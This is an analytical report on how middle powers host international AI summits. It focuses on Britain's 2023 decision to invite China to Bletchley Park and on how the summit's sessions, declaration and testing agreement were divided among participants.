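# Middle powers in international AI governance and the question of inviting China to AI summits

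## What middle powers are and what a summit host decides

Governments have held a series of international summits on the dangers, uses and possible regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland is preparing one in Geneva for 2027. Most of these hosts are middle powers, roughly meaning states that have influence in diplomacy or technology but are not superpowers. Each has had to decide whether and how to include China, the second-largest developer of AI and the chief rival of the United States. The hosts rely on American companies for much of their AI, and several rely on the American military for defence.

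The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows how far ahead the United States and China are. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, about 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. All other countries, including those in the European Union, shared the remaining 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The computing figures exclude facilities that their owners keep secret, and they count machines by location, not by who owns or rents them. Some other countries do hold important parts of the supply chain. Three companies, two of them South Korean, sell more than 60% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

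### Three definitions and the objections to them

The term "middle power" began as an argument for a seat on the UN Security Council. Canadian officials put it forward during the negotiations that created the United Nations, when Canada and Australia both wanted seats (Robertson and Carr, 2023, *Is anyone a middle power?*). The bid failed, but the term stayed in use, and scholars have argued ever since about which states it fits.

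One approach ranks states by economy, armed forces and population and looks for a group below the great powers. Andrew Carr, a strategic-studies scholar, objects in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?* that the data never fell into clear patterns and gave little insight into how such states act. The rankings also don't match the lists scholars use, so something other than measurement was deciding which states belonged. Canada and Australia usually rank between 8th and 15th of 195 states, well above the middle. Russia, Brazil and Iran had the 11th, 12th and 18th largest economies in 2022, yet Robertson and Carr find that most writers leave them out.

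A behavioural definition identifies middle powers by what they do. Its classic statement is Cooper, Higgott and Nossal's *Relocating Middle Powers* (2007), a comparison of Australian and Canadian foreign policy first published in 1993. *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2018) summarises the account as saying that middle powers present themselves as good international citizens, seek multilateral agreements and step in to manage crises. They lack the resources to do this on every subject, so they concentrate on a few, which the literature calls niche diplomacy, and compensate with ideas, organising effort and coalitions of like-minded states.

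Critics call this definition circular because it defines middle powers as the states that practise middle-power diplomacy, and middle-power diplomacy as whatever those states practise. Efstathopoulos proposes fixing it by adding a test of results, so that a state qualifies only if it can also secure the outcomes it wants. This test is demanding for summit hosts. Holding a conference is plainly middle-power behaviour, but showing that the conference changed what the United States or China did requires separate evidence.

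Higgott (2026), one of the model's three original authors, writes that middle powers were never as public-spirited as the model implied and that the model is now out of date. He describes today's middle powers as pragmatic and says many of them hedge, keeping ties to both the United States and China to avoid depending on either. Australia, Japan and South Korea, for instance, cultivate trade with China while relying on the United States for security.

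The remaining approach is to accept a state's description of itself. As Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd called his country a middle power to claim a place for it among larger powers. According to Carr, writing for the Australian Institute, this worked at the G20, the forum of large economies, but failed at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. The objection to this approach is that outsiders learn very little from the term if a government need only announce that it is a middle power.

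Robertson and Carr identify a fourth definition, based on the function a state performs in international bodies, but conclude that scholars should retire the concept. They studied six states that call themselves middle powers, including Canada, South Korea and Indonesia, and found that middle-power theory no longer helped to explain or distinguish their conduct. Carr had earlier suggested keeping the term but reserving it for states that can defend themselves, cannot easily coerce others, and can reshape particular parts of the international system.

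The case against using "middle power" to predict how a state will behave is strong, but it has less force against using the term to mark out a group of states for study. This report uses the term for a state with real diplomatic or technical weight that is neither a superpower nor a member of the European Union. A state does not have to be a good international citizen to qualify. The definition excludes France, Spain and the Netherlands, which appear in this report as hosts or as parties to the disputes it covers.

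The main middle powers in AI governance are Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, Canada and Japan belong to the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, and South Korea is an American treaty ally. Switzerland is neutral. India, Brazil and the Emirates belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

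Other writers draw the list differently. *The concept of a middle power in international relations* (Jordaan, 2003) reserves the term for states that uphold the existing order, and so excludes India as a nuclear power outside the West. *Middle power moves* (Horton and Pula, 2026) counts Britain despite its permanent seat on the Security Council. In writing on AI, *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) instead uses the term "technological swing states" for South Korea, Singapore and India. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes the European Union because it hosts no developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

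### What an intermediary can do

An intermediary is a state that helps rivals meet or agree. It can host the meeting, draft text both will accept, keep a technical channel open between them, or belong to organisations on both sides. A government may do several of these at once, but success at one does not guarantee success at another.

The November 2010 G20 summit in Seoul is a useful precedent for hosting and drafting because China and the United States were on opposite sides. Cooper and Mo (2013) describe the dispute in *Middle Power Leadership and the Evolution of the G20*. The United States wanted numerical targets for current account surpluses and deficits, broadly the gap between what a country earns abroad and what it pays out. Germany and China, which ran large surpluses, refused. South Korea, as chair, secured a smaller agreement that members would settle "indicative guidelines"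 by June 2011 for judging when an imbalance was too large. According to press reports, the Korean president threatened to keep the meeting going until China and the other opponents accepted the deadline.

Canada continued the drafting in a working group that it co-chaired. In February 2011 the group brought China and the other members closer together by proposing several indicators of imbalance, including government debt and private savings. The chair of the Seoul summit had kept the negotiation going and set a date for it, but Cooper and Mo admit that the summit produced no breakthrough on currencies or imbalances. Their admission carries some weight because they admire this kind of diplomacy.

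In a technical channel, scientists and officials below ministerial level from rival states compare methods, such as ways of testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. These exchanges can continue when political talks have stalled. The natural participants are AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Few states can mediate these exchanges well, because a government needs to understand a technical argument to convey it well between rivals. The United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

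A state that belongs to both sides' organisations can hear each side's position early and speak as an insider in both. In 2010 Canada belonged both to the G20, which included the large developing countries, and to the smaller G8, which did not. Cooper and Mo think this gave Canada more room for initiatives but also stretched its diplomats. Brazil helped found BRICS while staying active in the older institutions that Western governments built. Joining can also have drawbacks. Horton and Pula report that Saudi Arabia has held back from BRICS because it fears upsetting the Trump administration while it seeks American investment.

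All four roles depend on the rivals finding a third party useful. Cooper and Mo warned in 2013 that middle powers would lose much of their room to act if China and the United States began settling matters between themselves. Open hostility can also limit middle powers, since either superpower may then treat contact with the other as disloyalty.

### The host's separate decisions

When South Korea hosted the G20 in 2010, it had an advantage that no AI summit host has had, because the G20's membership was fixed and nobody had to decide whether to invite China. Cooper and Mo write that when President George W. Bush called world leaders together in November 2008 for the first G20 leaders' meeting, he considered several groupings and chose the existing list of G20 finance ministries because it was ready to use. The AI summits started without such a list, so each host draws up its own. The invitation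 is one of five decisions a host makes about any difficult guest.

The host decides which governments to invite. It can also invite companies or academics from a country whose government does not attend, which brings in expertise without official recognition.

**Rank.** A host can invite a head of government, a minister or an official, but the invited government decides whom to send. If the invitation is for its president, it can still send a deputy minister. Sending a low-ranking delegate may signal displeasure, or caution about a meeting whose outcome is hard to predict.

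**Access to sessions.** Most summits have several sessions. Heads of state or government, or their direct representatives, attend the leaders' session, and ministers or their deputies attend the ministerial session. A host may also hold a restricted session for like-minded states, meaning governments it regards as sharing its values and security interests. Hosts can also consult governments outside these sessions. Before the Seoul summit, South Korea asked senior African officials for their views on the agenda, although their governments had no seat at the summit.

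The host decides who appears in the published list of participants and the group photograph, which show audiences at home and abroad who attended. A host under pressure from its own legislators may want a guest to join the discussion but stay out of the photograph. The guest may care more about being seen with the leaders than about taking part in the talks.

Most summits end with a declaration, which governments endorse by agreeing to be listed beneath it. Endorsement normally creates no legal obligation. The host decides who sees the draft, how early, and whose objections lead to changes. It may also open the list to governments that did not attend.

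These decisions are independent of one another. A government can attend every session and endorse nothing, or endorse a declaration that others wrote before its delegates arrived. Saying that a host "invited China" therefore doesn't specify which sessions China could attend, whether it helped draft the declaration, or whether it endorsed it. Critics and defenders of the same summit can each describe it accurately while referring to different parts of it.

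### Breadth and depth

The host's decisions about the text and the guest list affect each other. Breadth is how many states join a text, and depth is how much it requires of them. Suppose commitments are scored by how demanding they are, and five negotiating states will accept at most 8, 7, 6, 3 and 2. A text that all five join can require no more than 2, while one limited to the first three can require 6.

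| States in the agreement | Most the text can require | Members multiplied by requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First one | 8 | 8 |
| First two | 7 | 14 |
| First three | 6 | 18 |
| First four | 3 | 12 |
| All five | 2 | 10 |

If every state counts equally, the club of three does best, with a total of 18 against 10 for the universal text. Many proposals for agreements among like-minded states rely on this arithmetic.

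The result changes when the reluctant state is the one whose conduct matters most. If the fifth state counts *w* times as much as any other, the universal text is worth 2 × (4 + *w*), which exceeds the club's 18 when *w* is greater than 5. The dispute in Seoul was similar. A club without Germany and China could easily have adopted numerical targets, but those two countries had some of the surpluses that the targets were meant to limit.

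The example also treats each state's limit as fixed, but limits are seldom fixed in a negotiation. A government may accept 6 only if its rival does too, in which case leaving the rival out lowers what the remaining members will promise. A host can also avoid the choice by offering two documents, a modest one for everybody and a stricter one for those willing to sign it. Finally, the numbers measure promises rather than compliance, so a state that endorses a text at 6 and ignores it has contributed less than one that endorses a text at 2 and complies.

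Shares of computing power give a rough idea of how much each country's endorsement matters. A text endorsed by every country except China would cover about 85% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. A text endorsed by every country except the United States would cover 25%, and one endorsed by every country except those two would cover 10%. Computing power is an imperfect measure of risk, and a government's signature does not commit the companies on its territory. Still, these figures show why a host deciding whether to invite China has to consider how the United States would react. If inviting China led the United States to stay away, the host would gain the country with 15% of the computing power and lose the one with 75%.

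## Britain decides to invite China, June to October 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington, that Britain would host the first AI safety summit. According to the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he would stress the role of "likeminded allies and companies" in building an international framework for safe AI. The release mentioned China only as one of the two countries ahead of Britain in AI. Fifteen weeks later, the government confirmed that it had invited China to the summit.

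Sunak hoped to make Britain both the intellectual and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He could already offer a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in government funding, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

Britain had also left the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act. A summit gave Britain a way to influence AI rules before it had written its own. Under the draft EU law, organisations using "high risk" AI would have to assess the risks, log what their systems did and give internal data to the authorities on request. British officials wanted something less "draconian", according to a Financial Times report cited in *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, a Reuters story carried by VOA. The June press release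 presented Brexit as an advantage that let Britain move faster. The House of Commons science committee was less confident, warning in its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), that if Britain passed no law of its own for three years, the EU's could become the standard and prove hard to displace.

At first Sunak expected to work with friendly governments. On 4 July MPs asked him whether the summit might lead to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include China and Russia. He replied that any such body was a long way off, and that talks "with like-minded countries" were a sensible first step.

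### Japan's G7 process and the allies' objections

Japan was leading a separate effort that left China out. It chaired the G7 in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit in May the leaders agreed to launch talks on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI (European Commission, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). The framework also included an analysis of priority risks and joint projects on responsible AI tools. Arab News Japan (2023) reported that a Japanese government spokesman called the guidelines a "great achievement" for Japan's year in the chair.

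Britain's aims for its summit were more modest. On 4 September the UK government listed five:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI
- a process for further international collaboration
- safety measures for individual organisations
- joint research, including on how to test models
- a demonstration of AI's benefits

The G7's code of conduct went further than a shared understanding of risk in one respect, because it set out what companies should do. This fits the trade-off between breadth and depth. But the members' own approaches still ranged from comprehensive laws to guidelines for single sectors, according to *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. A voluntary code let them publish something together without settling those differences.

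Britain was keen to invite China, but in August Japan told London it would not support this, according to government sources in both countries cited by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. Japan thought the G7 should reach some consensus before China joined top-level talks. The alternatives included separate meetings, one of them a summit for G7 leaders only. *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed the Nikkei report and quoted a Chinese scholar, Cui Hongjian, who said that Japan wanted to be the only Asian country in the discussion. Global Times has an interest in showing the G7 divided, and Cui's claim is a guess about motive, though Japan clearly had a stake in its own process succeeding.

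There is less evidence that the United States and the EU resisted. Air Street Press, an investor's blog that opposed inviting China, referred to a report that China would probably attend "in some capacity" over the objections of the EU, the United States and Japan. None of the three boycotted the summit over China's presence. Vice-President Kamala Harris and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, both confirmed that they would attend. On 30 October, four days after Britain announced that China had accepted, the leaders of the G7 (2023) wrote that they looked forward to the summit. Japan had asked that the G7 finish its principles and code before the summit, and it had done so by that date, two days before the summit began.

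Britain was therefore able to invite China and still have the United States take part. President Joe Biden did not attend but sent his vice-president. President Emmanuel Macron of France also did not attend. British newspapers called the presidents' absence a snub, but did not connect either absence with China.

### The spying case and the confirmation of 19 September

On 10 August Sunak appointed Matt Clifford, a technology expert, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, as representatives to prepare the summit. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed China's participation, the date and the guest list among the questions still open that day. Bradford (2023), a legal scholar who studies technology regulation, wrote that the biggest decision facing British officials was whether to invite China or hold a more exclusive meeting for the G7 and other democracies.

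At the end of August, James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit Beijing in five years. Also at the end of August, the Commons science committee recommended inviting "as wide a range of countries as possible" to the summit. It also wanted a separate forum in which liberal democracies could discuss protecting themselves against hostile states and other enemies of their values. The plan the government had settled on by late October closely resembled these recommendations.

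On 10 September, *The Sunday Times* reported that police had arrested two men in March, one of them a researcher in Parliament, on suspicion of spying for China. Few people had known of the arrests. Sunak raised the matter with China's premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in India that weekend. He told Li that actions seeking to undermine British democracy were "completely unacceptable" (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*). China called the allegations a witch-hunt.

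The following day the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, made a statement to MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Security Update Debate*, 2023). Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom China had sanctioned, replied that there was "a potential espionage cell" around Westminster. He asked why ministers would not call China a threat and act accordingly (Parallel Parliament, *Security Update*, 2023). His question concerned Britain's wider policy on China as well as the summit. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had been preparing to label China a threat when she lost office, and Sunak had chosen the milder phrase "epoch-defining challenge".

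Both arrested men said they were innocent. Prosecutors charged them in April 2024 but later dropped the case (Stallard, 2025, *The China spies case's million-dollar question*), so no court tested the allegation that had most embarrassed the government in September 2023. A parliamentary committee then found that the process behind the decision to drop the case was "shambolic" at times, but saw no sign of a co-ordinated high-level attempt to stop the prosecution (Dunton, 2025, *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds 'shambolic' processes in government*).

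On 19 September, nine days after the story broke, Cleverly confirmed that Britain had invited China. He said the government could not protect the British public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. A Downing Street spokesperson said that Britain "must be in the room" with China. *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Sunak's representatives were still working out with Beijing what form its participation would take. Earlier that month, *The Guardian* had reported that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit because of the spying concerns.

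The uncertainty irritated Beijing. In an editorial that month, the state newspaper China Daily accused Sunak's government of "flip-flopping" over the invitation and of letting domestic pressure or Washington decide its China policy.

### The announcements of 26 October

China also had reasons to hesitate. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The next day President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for collaboration between countries and opposed "unilateral coercive measures". *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a comment that the London think tank Chatham House published two days before the summit, suggested that Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

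On 26 October Dowden told the BBC that China had accepted, adding that Britain would have to see who turned up (James and Muvija M, Reuters). In a speech at the Royal Society the same day, Sunak said, "And yes – we've invited China," and acknowledged that some people wanted it excluded. He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

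By then it was public that Chinese officials would attend the first day and that the second was for like-minded countries. On the second day, Sunak would meet a small group of companies and experts while his science secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired ministerial talks. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported this plan and the reaction from Conservative MPs.

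Truss wrote to Sunak that day and asked him to reconsider the invitation. City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* (2023) quotes the letter at length. She argued that China had used technology to oppress millions of people and regarded AI as a tool of state control and national security. She said Britain had already recognised the danger in 2020, when Dowden, then digital secretary, ordered the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from the country's 5G networks. She also wrote that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its record on international law.

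Bob Seely, a Conservative member of the foreign affairs committee who wanted a tougher policy towards Beijing, disagreed with her and called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had begun.

### Testing the case for inviting China

The government's case started from China's importance in AI, which was less obvious in 2023 than it became later. Analysts thought Chinese language models were two to three years behind the best American ones, according to *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total by the broker CLSA's count, but the number of models is a poor measure of their quality. The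 argument therefore depended on China's expected progress. By 2025 China was a clear second to the United States in notable models, so Sunak and Cleverly were right on this point.

Ministers then argued that the risks cross borders. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous to Britain wherever its developer is based. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the world could not have one Chinese way of ensuring safety and another for everybody else, because "that would not be safe".

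This shows that China's conduct matters to Britain, but not that a seat at a two-day meeting would change it. The government seldom explained why it would. When an MP asked what inviting China might mean for national security, ministers took four weeks to reply and then mostly repeated Cleverly's statement, without assessing the espionage risk (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2023).

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held a small expert workshop on the summit's aims, without government involvement. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by GovAI researchers Garfinkel and Heim, reported the discussion. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks, because the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, would leave China out by default and the United Nations might move too slowly.

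They also thought that timing mattered, because China had not yet settled its own rules for advanced AI and outsiders could still influence them. They expected China to accept a framework more readily if it had helped create it. Prominent Chinese academics had shown interest in the subject by signing a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and in October the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese scholars joined a call for tighter regulation.

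This is a better argument than the one ministers gave in public, because it explains how an invitation could affect what China does. It is also a forecast that nobody could check at the time. One workshop participant disagreed altogether, arguing that China's presence would make the summit less productive because others might come with less enthusiasm, arguments would be more likely, and some subjects would be hard to discuss freely in front of Chinese officials. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings would solve part of the problem.

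Sunak's plans for the summit also gave Britain a practical reason to invite China. He wanted an expert panel, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, to report on the state of AI science, with members nominated by the attending countries and organisations. If China did not attend, it would have no nominee, and the panel would look like one more Western body.

A summit without China would also have looked partial, and several G7 leaders were not coming. Chatham House observed that China's participation would help Britain to assert a role in global AI governance. Shen Yi of Fudan University went further in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), saying that the summit might lose all significance if China stayed away. He had good reason to exaggerate, but both comments suggest that Britain needed China for the summit's standing as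 well as for public safety, which gave Beijing some bargaining power.

### Testing the case against

Duncan Smith and other critics had two complaints about espionage. The first was that Chinese officials would learn things they should not. The concern was reasonable in general. MI5, the domestic security service, warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people, a figure the South China Morning Post repeated soon after the summit. But the Westminster allegations concerned people who had supposedly gathered information for China in secret. An invited delegation that attends openly is a smaller risk, though how small depends on the session. Ministers reading prepared speeches reveal almost nothing, but a closed discussion of how a particular model failed a safety test could reveal a good deal, especially as AI companies had given Britain privileged access to their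 systems.

Admitting China for the first day only was a sensible response to this, but it weakened the best reason for inviting China, which was that it would respect rules it had helped to write. If the serious work took place on the second day, among like-minded states, China would have little part in writing those rules. Qin An, a Chinese security scholar, complained to Global Times that Western countries were once again forming a "small circle" of core allies.

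Duncan Smith also complained about appearances. He told the *Daily Mail* in September that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", and HuffPost UK quoted the remark when Cleverly confirmed the invitation. By October Duncan Smith was saying that the policy smelled of appeasement. No arrangement of sessions could answer this objection, because he objected to the invitation itself. It is hard to establish whether the invitation made Britain look weak. Beijing's newspapers did mock the government in October, but for hesitating over the invitation.

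Truss was right about state control. China was doing advanced research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, as Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told *Time* magazine. But Britain's five objectives dealt with dangers from the most powerful models and did not include surveillance. Excluding China would not have reduced its surveillance, and Britain could invite it without approving of the practice. Truss's point is stronger as a warning about a summit's scope. Countries will find it easier to agree with China about biological weapons than about how governments may watch their citizens, so a host that wants a joint statement will be tempted to leave surveillance out.

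Her doubt about compliance is weakest when applied to this summit, because none of the five objectives involved a legal obligation. The main text Sunak wanted was a statement about the nature of the risks, which would give governments almost nothing to violate. The Huawei comparison fails for a similar reason. Britain removed Huawei's equipment because its networks would have depended on it for years, but a meeting would not make Britain dependent on China.

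A stronger version of Truss's argument is that China could gain a reputation for responsibility by signing a text that required nothing of it. Air Street Press came close to this when it said that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, particularly while they still disagreed among themselves. Truss's doubt would matter more at any later summit that sought real commitments, because there would need to be a way to check that China and other signatories were keeping them.

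### Whether narrow cooperation can survive rivalry

The underlying question in the dispute was whether rivals can cooperate on one subject while competing on nearly everything else. Three specialists discussed it in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), which *Time* published the day after the summit closed. By then, China had attended and endorsed the declaration.

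Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technological capabilities at George Washington University, thought the invitation was important because China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models. He considered China behind. Baidu's chatbot, the best-known Chinese rival to ChatGPT, sometimes performed worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese, though Ding expected heavy investment to narrow the gap.

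Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that countries can cooperate without good relations. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, during the Cold War, to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He also doubted that Washington could rely on export controls and on coordination with close allies through the G7. He saw the summits as a useful addition to both the G7 and direct talks with China.

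Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, was sceptical. He said the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China" over AI and had tightened its chip controls weeks before the summit. He also said American diplomats commonly complain that when they try to keep shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider contest, China uses them as leverage. Drexel described this as the American perception. He accepted that Chinese officials might be worried about advanced AI, but thought they might also be joining the safety discussion to gain time for their own developers.

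Trager's example proves that narrow cooperation between enemies is possible, but it is weaker evidence about how likely such cooperation is in AI. The 1968 treaty mainly restrained other countries, and the two superpowers kept their arsenals. An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists would be similar, because the United States and China would both benefit and neither would have to slow down. Drexel's doubts are harder to answer for an agreement to limit the most advanced models, which would require each country to restrain its own development and trust the other to do the same.

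Drexel described one way rivalry might help. If Chinese leaders came to believe that export controls had put American AI out of reach, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the United States down. The United States, being ahead, would then have less reason to agree.

A middle power also has most to offer in the easier kind of agreement. A year later, as another British foreign secretary prepared to visit Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that British and Chinese security interests had aligned on advanced AI that terrorists could misuse or that could escape human control. It recommended "carefully scoped" engagement on those dangers but did not expect progress on human rights or Chinese influence operations.

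## How Bletchley Park and Seoul divided their sessions, 2023 and 2024

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain had reserved the second day for like-minded countries, but China later announced that its delegate had attended one of that day's several meetings.

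### China's public role on the first day

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session at Bletchley Park and shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The UK government's published programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had set aside part of this session for comments by "nations at the frontier of AI development". Britain therefore publicly presented China as a leading AI power, which was also the reason ministers had given for inviting it.

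Wu said countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", Coulter and Sandle reported for Reuters. He also asked for AI technologies to be publicly available "on open source terms", which broadly means that anyone may download, run and adapt them. Bill Drexel, the sceptical Washington analyst, told Henshall that both remarks hinted at tension with the United States. He took the first as an allusion to American controls on chip exports. On the second, he said China benefits from open release, while some people in the West were turning against it because they feared criminals or terrorists would misuse the most powerful models.

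Wu's position suited China, which was behind, because its developers could learn from any model that an American company published. It also appealed to poorer countries that could not afford to build their own. The state news agency Xinhua's report, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, emphasised the appeal to these countries. It said the delegation asked for developing countries to have more say in governing AI and promoted Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative.

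Eight roundtables took up most of the rest of the day. Ministers from two middle powers led discussions on severe risks, François-Philippe Champagne of Canada on misuse and Josephine Teo of Singapore on loss of control. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a third, on unpredictable advances in what models can do. His group concluded that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to be dangerous, according to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summaries don't record who held which view, so Zeng may not have shared this one. Still, a Chinese scientist chaired a discussion of the main drawback to open release on the same day that a Chinese vice-minister argued for it, which is less likely to happen when a host invites only officials.

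The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent also attended, alongside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Samsung, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

### What governments endorsed

That day 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or because they do not behave as intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

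The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration said that companies developing frontier AI models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

The governments asked less of themselves in the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The declaration is not binding and includes no way to check whether anyone has acted on it.

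The declaration therefore had broad support but asked little of its signatories. China's endorsement is good evidence that Beijing was willing to describe the dangers in the same words as Washington, but weak evidence of what China would do, because it was free to interpret almost everything the text asked for. For the same reason, the American endorsement is weak evidence of what the United States would do.

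The declaration also avoided the subjects on which governments were least likely to agree. It affirmed human rights and privacy in general terms but did not mention state surveillance or democracy. It did not address Liz Truss's earlier objection to China's use of AI for state control.

Britain saw the number and range of signatories as an achievement in itself. Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, later told MPs that the signatories represented most of the world's population (Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). This was true only because China had signed, since the other signatories together have a little under half the world's people. Britain also kept the list of signatories open, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

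### Two sets of meetings on the second day

The programme for 2 November had two parallel tracks, Sunak's small group and Michelle Donelan's ministerial talks. Many later accounts of China's exclusion treat them as one meeting.

Sunak's track had two sessions, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). The first covered international priorities for the next five years. Britain expected representatives of the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations to attend in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore to join by video. The second brought in the heads of AI companies to discuss a plan for governments to help test models before release.

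The result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on behalf of the EU, ten companies and ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer tests frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. The tests would cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. The governments also planned to share results, where safe, with other countries where a model would be used, and to work towards common standards.

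These plans were voluntary and depended on each government's circumstances, but they went further than the declaration, which had encouraged companies to test their models. Under the plans, governments accepted a role in the testing themselves, which the UK government described as a move away from leaving decisions about safety solely to companies.

Far fewer countries joined the testing agreement, the more demanding of the two texts. China was one of 18 countries that endorsed the declaration on the first day but did not join the agreement on the second. The others included India, Brazil, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, all middle powers. None of the ten companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent had attended the summit.

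### Where was Wu on 2 November?

Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph on the second day, and Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants. At the closing news conference, a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China. Sunak did not answer directly. He said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought Britain would never reach an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong".

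According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, China's science ministry announced the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November. Asked why Wu had been absent from the public events, the ministry referred questions to the British department responsible. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

The Reuters headline and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an account of the summit from the following week, both placed Wu in the leaders' meeting. The ministry itself described a ministerial meeting, which fits Donelan's track better. Japan's ministry also distinguished between leaders' and ministerial levels.

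British documents support the same conclusion. On 2 November Britain announced that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support an international scientific report on frontier AI, and listed China among them. The chair's summary attributes the commitment to work on the report to "Digital Ministers". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the second day's roundtables, records the request for countries to nominate advisers to the report as coming from a session that Donelan chaired. A Chinese vice-minister of science would have had an obvious reason to attend that session.

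This evidence is circumstantial. Britain published no attendance list for the roundtables, and its list of countries supporting the report may just include every country at the summit. Horsfall wrote in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials attended both days but that Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks. Wu most likely joined a closed ministerial session and did not attend Sunak's.

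### Four explanations for his absence from public view

Reuters listed several possible reasons for keeping Wu out of public view. Treating Sunak's restricted session and the silence about the ministerial meeting as separate decisions makes these reasons easier to judge.

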